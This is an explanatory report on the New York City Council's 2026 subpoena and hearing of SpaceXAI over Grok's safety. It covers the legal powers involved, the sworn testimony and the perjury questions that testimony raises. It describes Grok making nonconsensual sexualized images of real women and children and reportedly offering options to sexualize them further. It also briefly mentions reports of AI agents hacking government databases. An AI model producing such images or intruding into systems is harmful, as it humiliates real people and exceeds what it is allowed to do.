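# The New York City Council's October 2026 inquiry into SpaceXAI and the safety of Grok

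## The company, the chatbot and the Council

On October 16, 2026, Gabriela Castillo Madrid, senior manager of global government affairs at SpaceXAI, testified to the New York City Council about the safety of Grok. SpaceXAI is the artificial intelligence business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, and Grok is its chatbot, which can also make and edit images. The company had missed a first hearing on October 5, and Castillo Madrid appeared only after the Council issued a subpoena. Julie Menin, the Speaker of the Council, said she had used Grok to create a sexualized image of herself within seconds, and asked Castillo Madrid how that was possible given Grok's "strict controls", according to The Riverdale Press' *‘Unable to produce answers to basic questions’* (2026). Menin called the testimony unacceptable and not credible, as EFE's *Concejo de Nueva York califica de “poco creíbles” las respuestas de SpaceX*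 (2026) reported. The Council also heard from Devin Kim, a former employee who alleges that the company fired him for raising safety concerns about Grok, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*.

### From xAI to SpaceXAI

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a separate company, with Grok as its chatbot. xAI later took over X, the social network formerly called Twitter. SpaceX then bought xAI on February 2, 2026, bringing the chatbot and the social network under one parent, according to Development Corporate's *The Common Control Troika*, a consultancy's account of the mergers. The Next Web (2026) reported that SpaceX paid in shares, valuing xAI at about $250 billion and the combined company at $1.25 trillion. Two days after the deal, Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described xAI as having billions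 of dollars in debt and growing trouble with regulators because Grok had spread sexualized images, a problem that was public before SpaceX bought the company.

SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, has since gone public, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on June 12, 2026. Musk still controls the company. He held 85.1% of the votes before the share sale, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). SpaceX's prospectus, the *S-1/A*, put his share of the votes after the sale at about 82.4%, nearly all of it through a separate class of stock. He is also chief executive and chairman. The subpoena called for Musk or another representative of the AI unit, and the company sent a government-relations official to testify in October. She can pass on what the company's engineers have told her about Grok's controls, but she presumably did not build them, so her testimony may be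 limited.

Musk renamed xAI as SpaceXAI in July 2026, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. On October 4, the day before the hearing that the company missed, he said that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI. Chu (2026) explained in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* that President Donald Trump had called for a shift toward the term "Super Intelligence". Musk gave no timetable for the change, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk Says He Will Rename SpaceXAI To SpaceXSI* (2026). By late November the company was answering the press as SpaceXSI, judging by Barmann's *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (2026). The Council's announcements of the October hearing use SpaceXAI.

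The mayor and city council of Baltimore sued over Grok in March 2026. The City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026) names four defendants: X Corp., x.AI Corp., x.AI LLC and Space Exploration Technologies Corp., which is SpaceX's full name. Statements from "X" and "xAI" may thus come from different companies in the same group, even when both concern Grok.

### Grok inside X

People can use Grok in its own app or on X. KQED dates Grok's integration into X to December 2024, at first for premium subscribers. A subscriber could tag the @grok account in a post, ask for a change to an image, and receive the altered image as a public reply. In December 2025 the company opened image generation to all X users. An international outcry followed within weeks, and on January 8, 2026 xAI restricted the feature again. Associated Press' *Musk's Grok chatbot restricts image generation after global backlash to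 sexualized deepfakes* (2026) carried the news a day later. (A deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording, usually of a real person.)

Most image programs return a new picture only to the user, who decides whether to show it to anybody. Because Grok is connected to X, a stranger could ask it to alter a photograph that someone else had posted there, and the result would appear in public straight away. A South Carolina woman who is suing xAI says that this happened to her. According to the court filings that KQED describes, she posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on January 2 and found the next day that Grok had used it to make a new image of her and had posted the result publicly. Another plaintiff in the same case alleges that a relative used Grok to alter pictures of her, and those images never appeared on X. If both accounts are right, limits on what Grok posts in public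 replies could have helped the first woman but not the second.

### What the Council is, and what a hearing can do

The New York City Council is the city's legislature. Its 51 members, each elected from a district, pass local laws, approve the city budget and oversee the agencies the mayor runs. The members choose the Speaker, who leads the Council and largely decides which bills come to a vote. Menin has been Speaker since January 2026. The Council is independent of the mayor, and the two sometimes clash. This year Mayor Mamdani's administration sued to challenge Local Law 129 of 2026, which would give school paraprofessionals a one-time payment, and the Council has filed a reply in court.

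The Council does much of its work in committees, which examine bills and question officials in their field. The Committee on Technology, which Council Member Carmen De La Rosa chairs, normally deals with the city government's own computers and software. At a typical hearing in October 2024, under an earlier chair, an official from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation testified that the office had completed 31 of the 37 actions in its AI plan, and the office argued against proposed oversight legislation, as the New York City Council recorded. The Council's main AI laws have also concerned the city government. In November 2025 it approved bills that set up an Office of Algorithmic Accountability and require standards for the city's use of AI, according to the New York City Council (2025).

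The Council departed from that routine by questioning private AI developers about their products. The October 5 session was a hearing of the full Council, which CBS News' *New York City Council AI hearing on Monday to feature testimony* called rare. The Committee on Technology held the October 16 session.

Both were oversight hearings, in which legislators gather information in public and decide whether the law needs changing. The Council holds them on many subjects. One on fire safety, set for November 20, was to cover existing laws, their enforcement and possible new legislation, according to the New York City Council's *Press Releases*. Invited witnesses do not always come. *NYC council grills absent mayor’s office over pied-à-terre tax rollout* (Formoso, Prussin and Soisson, 2026) reported that officials from the mayor's office skipped an August hearing on a tax on second homes, citing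 pending litigation. SpaceXAI's absence on October 5 was unusual mainly because the company had received a subpoena.

An oversight hearing lacks the parts of a trial that help settle facts, though it can have an oath, hostile questions and exhibits. It has no judge or verdict, and the rules of evidence do not apply. In court, those rules keep out much second-hand testimony and require the side that offers a picture as an exhibit to show where it came from. A company on trial could also have its lawyers question the other side's witnesses and call its own expert. Castillo Madrid attended the October 16 hearing by videoconference, according to Calibre800's *NY CONSIDERA ‘INACEPTABLES’ LAS EXPLICACIONES DE SPACEX SOBRE LOS RIESGOS* (2026). At that hearing, Menin questioned the witness, supplied the evidence about the image and then judged the witness's credibility. A court would never let one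 person do all of that. Her finding that the testimony was "not credible" is the opinion of a well-placed politician and has no legal effect on SpaceXAI.

A witness who knowingly lies under oath risks prosecution, so Castillo Madrid's sworn answers carry more weight than a press statement would, but they are limited to what she knew.

In its letter to the company, the Council said the inquiry aimed to find out whether risks to public safety, privacy, consumers and other interests "warrant immediate legislative action", according to CNBC reporting relayed by Bot Mutiny's *SpaceX Agrees to Testify to NYC Council on AI Safety After Subpoena* (2026). The Council did not claim to be deciding guilt. A legislator may reasonably vote for a bill because a harm seems likely, while a prosecutor has to prove that a particular defendant broke a particular law. De La Rosa said afterwards that the committee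 would send follow-up letters and pursue more legislation, The Riverdale Press reported.

### Four kinds of image

Public argument about Grok tends to run several things together, and the evidence is hard to read without separating them.

Image generation creates a new picture from a written request, such as "a lighthouse in a storm". Image editing changes a picture that the user supplies. For example, a user might upload a photograph of a colleague in a blue jacket and ask for the jacket to be green. Editing raises a sharper problem of consent because the picture often shows an identifiable person who has no say in the request. Testing one function also reveals little about the other, since a system might refuse to undress the colleague in the photograph but still draw an invented person naked, or the reverse.

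A sexualized image presents a person in a sexual way, with or without nudity, such as a calendar photograph of an adult model posed suggestively in swimwear. An intimate image shows nudity or sexual conduct as a statute defines it, such as a nude photograph that an adult takes for a partner. Many laws cover only intimate images, the narrower category, so an altered photograph that puts a real woman in a bikini may humiliate her and still not be covered. Sexual images of children are covered by separate, much stricter laws, under the term child sexual abuse material.

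Officials who have criticized Grok often keep to these distinctions. Early in 2026 the office of Kirsten Gillibrand, a US senator from New York, cited reports that Grok was producing about one nonconsensual sexualized image a minute. It said only that making such images "may be in violation" of federal laws on child sexual abuse material and on nonconsensual intimate imagery. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, named intimate imagery and sexualized images separately when he announced a lawsuit in November, as Barmann reported. In a narrower reply to that suit, the company condemned child sexual abuse material and said that "explicit images of real people made without their consent" had no place on X or in Grok. That statement leaves open whether a bikini picture counts as "explicit", and much of the dispute is about such pictures.

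### Timeline, January to November 2026

- January: Grok's sexualized images of women and children cause an international outcry, and several countries move to block the chatbot. xAI restricts the image feature on January 8. Later in the month Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sues xAI in New York over altered images of herself, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal.
- February 2: SpaceX acquires xAI, and X with it.
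- March: Baltimore sues X, xAI and SpaceX under the city's consumer protection ordinance, and three Tennessee teenagers file a class action against xAI.
- June 11 and 12: Protesters put up a giant inflatable bust of Musk in Times Square to draw attention to Grok, as described in PinkNews' *Giant inflatable of Elon Musk appears in Times Square* (2026). SpaceX makes its stock market debut the next day.
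- September 28 to October 16: The Council issues its subpoena. Menin had not used the Council's subpoena power before, as Tissera (2026), in *The City Council has subpoenaed Elon Musk’s SpaceXAI*, reported. SpaceXAI misses the October 5 hearing and testifies on October 16.
- November 23: The attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sue over Grok's images. Both allege that the company treated weak protections as a selling point.

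Nine months passed between the outcry in January and the Speaker's demonstration in October. In that time the company announced restrictions, came under new ownership and changed its name, so the January images are poor evidence of how Grok behaved in October. The demonstration was one politician's experiment and cannot show how often Grok fails. The dispute is over Grok's safeguards, meaning any measures meant to stop the model from producing or spreading prohibited material, whether by refusing a request, limiting who may use a feature or taking an image down. The evidence on them comes from sworn company testimony, company documents, the Speaker's images, other witnesses, outside tests and lawsuits. The questions are what this evidence shows about how well the safeguards work and how far each kind can be trusted.

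## How the Council compelled SpaceXAI to testify

Between September 15 and 17, 2026, Menin wrote to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, asking them to take part in a hearing on October 5. *'These firms owe it to the public'* (Stan, 2026) describes their replies. Meta agreed and said it would send a senior leader. Google and Anthropic declined by the Council's deadline of Friday, September 25. Menin then authorized subpoenas for every company except Meta, to go out from 9 a.m. on Monday, September 28. OpenAI and Google agreed on Sunday, and Anthropic confirmed late that night, a few hours before its subpoena was due. SpaceXAI never answered, according to the Council, and Menin subpoenaed it on Monday.

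Only Meta agreed without a threat. The Riverdale Press' *Major AI firms will testify in front of city council, Menin says* (2026) summarized a Council news release that made the same point. The Council had an interest in making its threat look effective, but the timing supports its claim, since two companies that had refused by Friday changed their minds over the weekend.

Menin and the Council's general counsel, Nwamaka Ejebe, wrote in a letter that the inquiry covered privacy, public safety, cybersecurity and economic stability. Menin also cited warnings from whistleblowers and AI executives, and reports that AI agents had hacked or tried to hack government databases. When it began, the inquiry was about AI risk in general, and Grok's images were at most a small part of it.

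Menin and Ejebe issued the subpoena to both Musk and SpaceX's AI unit, according to CNBC reporting relayed by Bot Mutiny. The company could comply by sending a representative other than Musk, though some coverage suggested that he had to appear himself. *Elon Musk al estrado* (Vazquez, 2026), for example, translates roughly as "Elon Musk to the witness stand".

### The missed hearing and the new date

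SpaceXAI sent nobody to the October 5 hearing, where the other four companies testified. Menin called the absence a "direct violation of the subpoena" and said the Council would take the matter to court, CNBC reported. The company had a week's notice of the subpoena and nearly three weeks' notice of the hearing.

On October 13 the Council announced that SpaceX had agreed to testify that Friday. Menin said SpaceX agreed after the Council told the company it would ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Finally Agrees To Testify* (2026) also reported that the company had faced possible court enforcement. SpaceX did not respond to CNBC's request for comment, so the only explanation for its change of mind comes from the Council.

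By testifying to the Committee on Technology, SpaceXAI avoided a session with all 51 members, but it also lost the benefit of having four competitors answer the same questions. It had the hearing largely to itself, and a former employee and a British member of parliament were there to testify against it. When CNBC reported the agreement, the company had not said who would appear. By the morning of October 16, *New York City Council to question SpaceX official over AI safety* (Norman-Diamond and Cirrone, 2026) had named Castillo Madrid, who testified by video.

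### Where the Council gets the power

The Council's power to investigate comes from section 29 of the New York City Charter, which is in effect the city's constitution. The full Council, sitting as a "committee of the whole", and each of its standing committees can investigate matters relating to the property, affairs or government of the city, to the Council's other powers, or to the carrying out of the Charter and the city's laws. Standing and special committees can require people to attend, question them under oath and make them hand over books, papers and other evidence. The section does not exempt private companies.

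SpaceXAI is not a city agency, and how it trains a chatbot is not obviously part of the "affairs" of New York City. The Council's best argument would probably have been that it needed the testimony to write local laws, which is another of its powers, so the letter's references to legislation mattered legally. The Council had also published AI bills on September 25, three days before the subpoena, and could show them to a judge to explain what the testimony was for. SpaceXAI would have had a much better case against a subpoena that seemed meant only to embarrass Musk.

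The company could also have raised a more technical objection. The part of section 29 on compelling witnesses refers to standing and special committees, but the October 5 hearing was held by a Committee of the Whole. A lawyer might therefore have argued that the full Council can investigate but cannot force anyone to come. A judge may well have found that reading too narrow. The October 16 hearing avoided this problem because it was held by the Committee on Technology, a standing committee.

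### What happens to a witness who stays away

The Council cannot fine or jail a witness who ignores its subpoena. It has to ask the State Supreme Court, New York's main trial court, to enforce the subpoena. Section 2308(b) of the Civil Practice Law and Rules, the state's code of civil procedure, sets out the procedure for subpoenas that call a witness to appear somewhere other than a court. The Judiciary Law sets the penalties for disobeying a judge.

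| Stage | What can follow |
|---|---|
| The witness ignores the subpoena | The witness owes the issuer a penalty of up to $50, plus any damages that the absence caused |
| The Council asks the court to enforce it | If the judge finds that the subpoena was authorized, the judge must order compliance and can add costs of up to $50. The judge can also have a sheriff bring the witness in |
| The witness disobeys the judge's order | Civil contempt: a fine that covers the Council's losses or, if it can prove none, its costs plus up to $250, and possibly jail until the witness complies. Criminal contempt: up to $1,000, 30 days in jail, or both |
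| The witness comes but refuses, without reasonable cause, to answer a proper question | The judge can jail the witness until he or she answers |

These sums are trivial for a company of SpaceX's size. The judge's order is the more serious threat, because if the company still refused, it would be defying a court. A judge can hold an executive in contempt for knowingly helping a corporation disobey, though the corporation itself cannot be jailed. SpaceX had also been public for only four months, and presumably did not want to explain a contempt finding to its new shareholders.

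A company that thinks a subpoena is invalid can challenge it before the Council sues. It can ask the Council to withdraw or change the subpoena and, if that fails, ask the Supreme Court to cancel it. SpaceXAI does not seem to have done either before October 5.

The Council had its own reasons to avoid a lawsuit. Even a strong case could have taken months with appeals, and the Council might have lost. City & State's *Where are the subpoenas Julie Menin touted?* (August 2026) pointed out that a defeat in court could weaken the Council's later subpoenas. The article was about a possible fight with the mayor's administration, but the risk was arguably greater with SpaceXAI because the Council had so little experience subpoenaing private companies.

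The last row of the table is relevant to the testimony on October 16. A witness who refuses to answer can be jailed, at least in principle, but one who truthfully says "I don't know" has answered the question. BKReader reported that Castillo Madrid testified she was unaware of Devin Kim's dismissal and of the concerns he had raised. If that is true, the Council could not have forced a better answer from her by going to court and would have needed a different witness.

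### A company and a witness outside New York

The Council would probably have had no way to compel Musk to testify in person if he had stayed out of New York. He lives in Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated and has its headquarters, and New York's subpoena power generally stops at the state line. Under the Judiciary Law, even a court can summon only a witness "found in the state", and a New York sheriff cannot bring in a witness from Texas. Many states help enforce one another's subpoenas under a uniform law on pretrial evidence, but that law covers subpoenas issued under a court's authority, and the Council's was not.

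The Council had an easier case for compelling the company itself. A New York court can exercise power over an out-of-state company in a matter that arises from its business in the state. SpaceXAI offers Grok to people in New York City, and the Council was asking about the risks of AI products to those people, so the connection was fairly direct. SpaceXAI could have replied that its staff build and run Grok elsewhere, and that a company with users all over the country should not have to answer to every city council. I think the Council had the stronger argument, but no judge had to decide the question because the company agreed to appear.

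### Earlier subpoenas, and threats of them

Menin had talked for months about using the Council's subpoena power before she first did so. In January, Kelner (2026), of the law firm Covington, wrote in *New York City Council Poised to Reinvigorate Investigative Authorities* that Menin intended to subpoena private parties "for the first time" and to go after what she called "bad actor corporations". If Kelner was right that the Council had not done this before, SpaceXAI may be the first private company it has ever subpoenaed.

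Earlier Councils rarely used their subpoena power. In 2023 the police department repeatedly sent no one to oversight hearings, and several members wanted to compel its officials to testify. The Council, then under Speaker Adrienne Adams, never issued a subpoena, according to City & State. In July 2026 Menin threatened the Department of Education with a subpoena after waiting months for contracts. Alex Camarda of Reinvent Albany, an open-government group, told City & State that a threat can be more useful than the subpoena itself. The September weekend fits that view, since three companies gave in before the Council had served them with anything.

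A much older Council subpoena went to court in *City Council v. Goldwater* (1940). A committee investigating a city hospital had demanded patients' records from the hospitals commissioner, and New York's highest court sided with the commissioner because the records were confidential between doctor and patient. The Council's power to investigate therefore does not override legal privileges. SpaceXAI could also have claimed privilege over, for example, its lawyers' advice about the Grok lawsuits, but it could hardly have used privilege to refuse to appear at all.

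### A government affairs manager instead of Musk or an engineer

By accepting Castillo Madrid, the Council got sworn testimony 18 days after it issued the subpoena, without having to sue and risk losing. It also showed other companies that it would follow through. The Council announced that all ten colleges and universities Menin invited to a hearing on sexual misconduct have since agreed to testify under oath. The SpaceXAI episode may have helped persuade them, but colleges have their own reasons to stay on good terms with the city.

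As a result, the Council heard from a witness who could not say much about how Grok works. When Menin asked how Grok had made a sexualized image of her, Castillo Madrid said that the safety team "could look into that specific instance", The Riverdale Press reported. An engineer from that team might have been able to explain which filter should have stopped the image and why it did not. Musk probably could not have given that detail, but he could have answered for decisions that a government affairs manager does not make, such as how many people work on safety and when to release a feature.

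SpaceXAI's choice of witness was fairly normal. On October 5, OpenAI sent its head of policy development and operations, Google sent its director of AI and emerging technology policy, and Meta sent its AI policy director for legislation. Only Anthropic sent a technical witness, Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. The Council had accepted policy staff from three other companies, so it would have been awkward to insist that SpaceXAI send an engineer.

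The Council could still have asked for a better-prepared witness. In federal lawsuits, a party can give a company a list of topics, and the company must send a witness who can testify to the information reasonably available to it on those topics, even if the witness had no personal knowledge of them beforehand. The Council could have tried to include similar terms in its agreement with SpaceXAI, though public accounts of that agreement mention only a date, a time and a committee.

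Documents might have been more useful than any witness. The Council's inquiry into prediction markets, where people bet on future events, produced figures on how much users lost by age and account type. A state judge referred to the Council's preliminary findings when temporarily barring one of the sites, Kalshi, from letting New Yorkers under 21 trade on sports. The equivalent for Grok would be records of how many requests for sexualized images SpaceXAI's filters blocked and let through, and what its staff did about complaints. Section 29 covers records as well as testimony. De La Rosa's planned follow-up letters could ask for SpaceXAI's records, but the company ignored the Council's first letter and can ignore the next ones unless the Council issues another subpoena.

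## What the companies said under oath

Castillo Madrid testified under oath on October 16, but few of her own words have reached the public. The Riverdale Press's account uses a news release written by the Council, which questioned her, and gives more space to Menin's opinion of the testimony than to the testimony itself. Calibre800's *NY CONSIDERA ‘INACEPTABLES’ LAS EXPLICACIONES DE SPACEX* (2026), which reprints a report by the Spanish news agency EFE in full, adds details, but also mostly through Menin. Press accounts report her answers about the image of Menin, the company's attention to safety and the dismissal of Devin Kim.

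### Castillo Madrid's answers

In the Council's release, the phrase "strict controls" appears in Menin's question about the image. Menin was probably repeating something Castillo Madrid had said earlier in the hearing, or something the company had put in writing. Anyone who wants to accuse the witness of a false statement would need to establish that she said this herself, because she can answer only for her own statements.

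If she did say that Grok has strict controls, one bad image would not make that false, since a control can be strict as written and still miss a request. The image would contradict her only if she had said that Grok cannot make such pictures or that the controls always stop them, and no account has her saying either.

Castillo Madrid's reply that the safety team could look into the image was partly reasonable. To explain a failure, engineers would need to know the exact request, the time, and whether the user was in Grok's own app or on X, and she could hardly have found all that out during the hearing. But a government affairs manager testifying about safety ought to know whether Grok's rules allow a user to make a sexualized image of a real person who has not agreed to it. She seems not to have said, since BKReader reported that she did not directly address the images.

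"Could look into" also commits the company to very little. The Council would get more by sending the safety team the image, the request and a deadline for a written answer.

According to Menin, Castillo Madrid's general message on safety was that the company is focused on it. Menin gave this one-line summary in order to reject the testimony, and it does not show whether Castillo Madrid supported the claim with staff numbers, test results or descriptions of particular filters.

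Accounts of her answer about Kim differ. BKReader describes her as unaware of the whole matter, and *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026), relaying the New York broadcaster PIX11, reports that she said she did not know about the incident. According to EFE, however, Menin found it extremely worrying that the witness avoided taking a position on the dismissal. Not knowing about a dismissal is quite different from declining to discuss it, but a single short answer could have given either impression.

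The only record of her answers on privacy, whistleblower protections and "rogue" AI (systems that act against their developers' intentions) is De La Rosa's description of them as inadequate.

### The other four companies and Menin's demand

The October 5 hearing was much broader. The Council had last met as a Committee of the Whole in 2022, to discuss the city's response to arriving migrants, according to Hell Gate's *Grilling the New Masters of the Universe* (2026). That preview listed officials from three city agencies and three former AI researchers as witnesses. One researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned with a warning that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Another, Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, had estimated a 70 percent chance that AI leads to global catastrophe. So Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta were answering questions about human extinction as well as about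 their products.

The four companies' representatives offered no clear solutions to AI's potential risks, according to *馬斯克 SpaceXAI 遭紐約傳喚作證 市議會聚焦 AI 倫理與潛在風險* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign press coverage. Expecting clear solutions is a harsh standard for some of those risks. Nobody has a proven method for keeping a much more capable AI system under human control, and an honest witness would have had to say so. The complaint is fairer on subjects such as privacy, because a company knows what data it keeps and could tell the Council.

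Menin demanded that all four companies commit, under oath, to holding back any model that fails internal or external safety evaluations, according to EFE. The companies faced this demand on the same day, but EFE's report does not include their answers, which would have shown whether each one agreed, refused or agreed with conditions.

Even an unqualified yes would have left much undecided. A safety evaluation is a set of tests, such as whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon. Some tests have a pass mark, while others produce only a score that people must interpret. If the company chooses the tests, sets the pass marks and interprets the scores, it can keep its promise fairly easily. Menin's mention of external evaluations partly addresses this problem, though an outside tester usually depends on the company for access to the model.

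The companies had already published commitments that sound similar. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 said the company would not release a model it judged "high" risk until it had reduced that risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 required safeguards before the release of a highly capable model, but said OpenAI might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. An executive could truthfully have told Menin that OpenAI holds back unsafe models without mentioning that exception. Menin could usefully have asked whether the company would still hold a model back if a competitor had not.

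Both of those documents dealt with severe dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, not sexualized images. If SpaceXAI had made the promise Menin wanted, and had understood "safety evaluations" in the same way, Grok could have passed every test and still produced the picture of her. The promise would also have applied only to the release of models, and a company can open an image tool to more users or loosen a filter without releasing a new model. For Grok's images, the Council would have needed a different commitment, perhaps that SpaceXAI would switch off the editing of photographs of real people whenever tests showed the filters were failing.

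EFE's report dates the demand to October 5 and does not mention Menin repeating it to Castillo Madrid on October 16. If she never did, the Council missed the simplest way to compare SpaceXAI with its competitors.

An oath adds less weight to a promise than to a statement of fact such as "we tested this model in June," which is either true or false. A witness who says "we will not release a model that fails" swears only to a present intention, and the company may change its mind a year later without making the testimony false. To make such a promise binding, the Council would have to write it into a law or a contract.

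### Why Menin and De La Rosa rejected the testimony

Menin's criticism varied with the setting. She kept to "unacceptable" in the Council's release and added "not credible" at the hearing. According to Kang, she told reporters afterwards that she believed the witness was lying even under oath. That remark was translated into Korean and back into English, so its exact wording is unreliable. If Kang's report is right about the substance, she made her most serious accusation outside the hearing and left it out of the written statements that the local press quoted.

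Calling testimony unacceptable, calling it not credible and calling it a lie are separate charges. Testimony can be unacceptable because it is unhelpful, even if every word is true. It is not credible if a sensible listener should not rely on it. Accusing the witness of lying makes a claim about what she believed, which needs much more evidence.

Menin's main argument was that the images contradicted the company's claim to be focused on safety. One image is weak evidence against such a loose claim, since a company could work hard on safety and still fail. According to EFE, Menin also said that Grok offered options for making the pictures more sexualized. This allegation is more damaging, because a filter can miss a request by mistake, but if Grok itself suggested going further, somebody probably designed it to do that, or at least did not stop it. That would be much harder to reconcile with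 a focus on safety, although the options may have been automatic suggestions that nobody at the company had reviewed.

Menin also said that Kim's testimony contradicted the company's. Kim told the committee that the company had considered "tasteful nudes" acceptable, according to EFE, and that very few of its technical staff worked on safety training. But Kim left in September 2025, 13 months before Castillo Madrid testified, so they could both have been right if the company had hired more safety staff or tightened its rules after the outcry in January. The two accounts would directly conflict only if she had said that the company was always careful, or if its practices had not changed since he left. The Council could have settled much of this by asking her how many people work on safety now. If it did, the press accounts do not include her answer.

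De La Rosa gave a different reason, saying that AI companies had been "unable to produce answers to basic questions" about privacy, guardrails, whistleblower protections and the risks of rogue AI. In one respect this is the best of the objections, because anyone with a recording of the hearing could check it, and it does not depend on Menin's image or on a former employee with a lawsuit. But De La Rosa spoke of companies in the plural and said that "they" cannot regulate themselves, while The Riverdale Press' headline applies her words to SpaceXAI alone. She may have meant all five companies, in which case the remark does not show that Castillo Madrid did worse than the others.

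The four subjects also differ in difficulty. Whether a company has a written whistleblower policy is a yes-or-no question, and since January 2026 California has required the largest AI developers, presumably including SpaceXAI, to give employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers. A witness who could not describe the company's reporting system would have been badly prepared, especially with Kim appearing at the same hearing. Privacy is similar, because the company must know whether it trains Grok on users' conversations. How to prevent a rogue AI is an open research problem, so a short, confident answer would have been more worrying than a hesitant one.

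De La Rosa also mentioned oversight through the Office of Algorithmic Accountability, according to EFE. That office deals with the city's own use of AI, so it would need wider powers to do much about Grok.

### Uninformed, evasive or false

Castillo Madrid's reported answers could be uninformed, evasive or false, depending on facts the public does not have. A witness is uninformed if she honestly says "I don't know", and evasive if she knows the answer but avoids giving it, even if everything she says is true. A false answer here means one the witness does not believe, since that is what matters for lying.

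| Reported answer | Uninformed if | Evasive if | False if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safety team "could look into" the image | She did not know what Grok's rules allow or how its filters work | She knew that the rules allowed such images and avoided saying so | She knew that the team could not or would not look into it |
| She was unaware of Kim's dismissal and allegations | Nobody had told her about him or his lawsuit | She had heard of the lawsuit but answered only for what she knew first-hand | She knew that the company had dismissed him and denied knowing it |
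| The company is focused on safety | She was repeating what colleagues had told her | She used a general claim to avoid giving numbers | She believed that the company neglected safety |

Her answer about the image looks partly uninformed and partly evasive. She probably could not explain the technical failure, but she could have said whether the image broke the company's rules. Her claim about safety is too general to classify without the rest of her testimony.

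Her answer about Kim prompted the accusation of lying, and there is a fair case on each side. Kim's dispute was public well before the hearing. He sued xAI and SpaceX in a California court in June, and Insurance Journal's *Musk’s xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) covered the case in the week that SpaceX went public. He alleged in his complaint that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts, particularly with Grok. A government affairs manager follows what politicians and the press say about her employer, so it would be surprising if she had missed a lawsuit that concerned the subject of the hearing, was filed just before the largest share sale ever, and came from a man who now runs a well-known AI safety organization.

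Her answer may also have an innocent explanation. Norman-Diamond and Cirrone described her as SpaceX's manager, while the Council gave her employer as SpaceXAI. If she worked for SpaceX in September 2025, Kim was dismissed from a different company, which SpaceX did not buy until February 2026. She may also have joined either business after he left. Or the company may have expected to fight Kim in court and chosen not to brief her on the case, as lawyers often do, because anything she said under oath could help the other side. Her answer would then be honest but the company's choice of witness evasive, and the Council would have a legitimate complaint against SpaceXAI but not against her.

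The exact wording of the question matters here. Nearly anyone outside the meeting where Mr. Kim was fired could honestly answer no to "Do you know why the company fired Mr. Kim?", but fewer people could honestly say no to "Have you ever heard of Mr. Kim's lawsuit?" The order of the witnesses could also matter. If Kim testified first and she was watching, she knew about his allegations by the time she spoke, so saying she was unaware of them would have been untrue unless she meant before that day.

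On this evidence, it is reasonable to doubt that she had never heard of Kim. Concluding that she lied goes much further, and Menin does not seem to have offered anything, such as an email or a briefing note, to support that conclusion.

### What perjury would require

Under New York's Penal Law, a person commits perjury by intentionally making a false statement that they do not believe to be true, either in testimony or in a signed document under oath. Testimony includes oral statements to any body with legal authority to hold the proceeding and administer the oath. A Council committee using its investigative powers under the City Charter should qualify, so the perjury law should cover Castillo Madrid's testimony even though she did not give it in court.

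The basic offense, perjury in the third degree, is a misdemeanor with a maximum of 364 days in jail. If the false testimony is also material, meaning it bears on the matter under investigation, the offense becomes perjury in the first degree, a felony with a maximum of seven years in prison. Her lawyers would probably fail if they argued that one manager's knowledge of one dismissal made no difference to an investigation of AI safety. The Council was also considering protections for AI whistleblowers, and New York courts have read materiality broadly enough to include statements that bear on a witness's credibility.

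Proving what she knew would be harder for a prosecutor. Press coverage of Kim's lawsuit shows that she could have known about it, and a jury might well think she did, but the prosecutor would have to prove it beyond reasonable doubt. New York also requires corroboration for a perjury conviction when only one witness says the statement was false, so if a former colleague claimed to have discussed Kim with her, the prosecutor would need other evidence to support that claim. The obvious evidence would be messages in which she discussed the lawsuit before October 16, and SpaceXAI would be the most likely to have them.

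An evasive answer is usually not perjury. In the best-known case, *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a film producer whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had once had one, which was true, but did not mention his own. The US Supreme Court threw out his perjury conviction because the answer was literally true, and said that the questioner should have pressed him. The ruling interpreted federal perjury law, but its practical lesson also applies to the Council. If Castillo Madrid said that the safety team could look into the image, and it could, she did not commit perjury by leaving out the rest.

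New York has another way to deal with a witness who only pretends not to know. In *People v. Ianniello* (1968), the state's highest court held that a false and evasive claim not to remember can amount to refusing to answer a grand jury, which is contempt. The Council would have more trouble using that approach because it is not a grand jury and would first have to persuade a judge that "I don't know" was effectively a refusal.

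Appearing by video might not protect her from prosecution, even if she was outside New York at the time. State law treats a statement made from one state to a listener in another as made in both. The prosecutor might still have to get her extradited, which is a lot of effort for a disputed answer about a personnel matter.

The Council cannot bring a criminal charge, but it can send the testimony to a district attorney, who decides whether to investigate. No referral appears in the accounts of the hearing. De La Rosa's planned follow-up letters may be more useful, since the Council could use them to ask SpaceXAI to state in writing when Castillo Madrid joined, what the company told her about Kim before the hearing, and whether it wants to correct any of her answers. Precise answers could clear her, though the Council would also learn something about the company from vague ones.

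The reports of the hearing by EFE, BKReader, The Riverdale Press and Kang include no response from SpaceXAI to Menin's verdict or to her accusation of lying.

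## How Grok makes and edits images, and the controls SpaceXAI documents

When Menin asked how Grok had made a sexualized image of her, Castillo Madrid said the safety team could look into it. Most of the usage rules, safety frameworks and test results that SpaceXAI has published concern text. The company has disclosed much less about how it controls images.

### How a request becomes a picture

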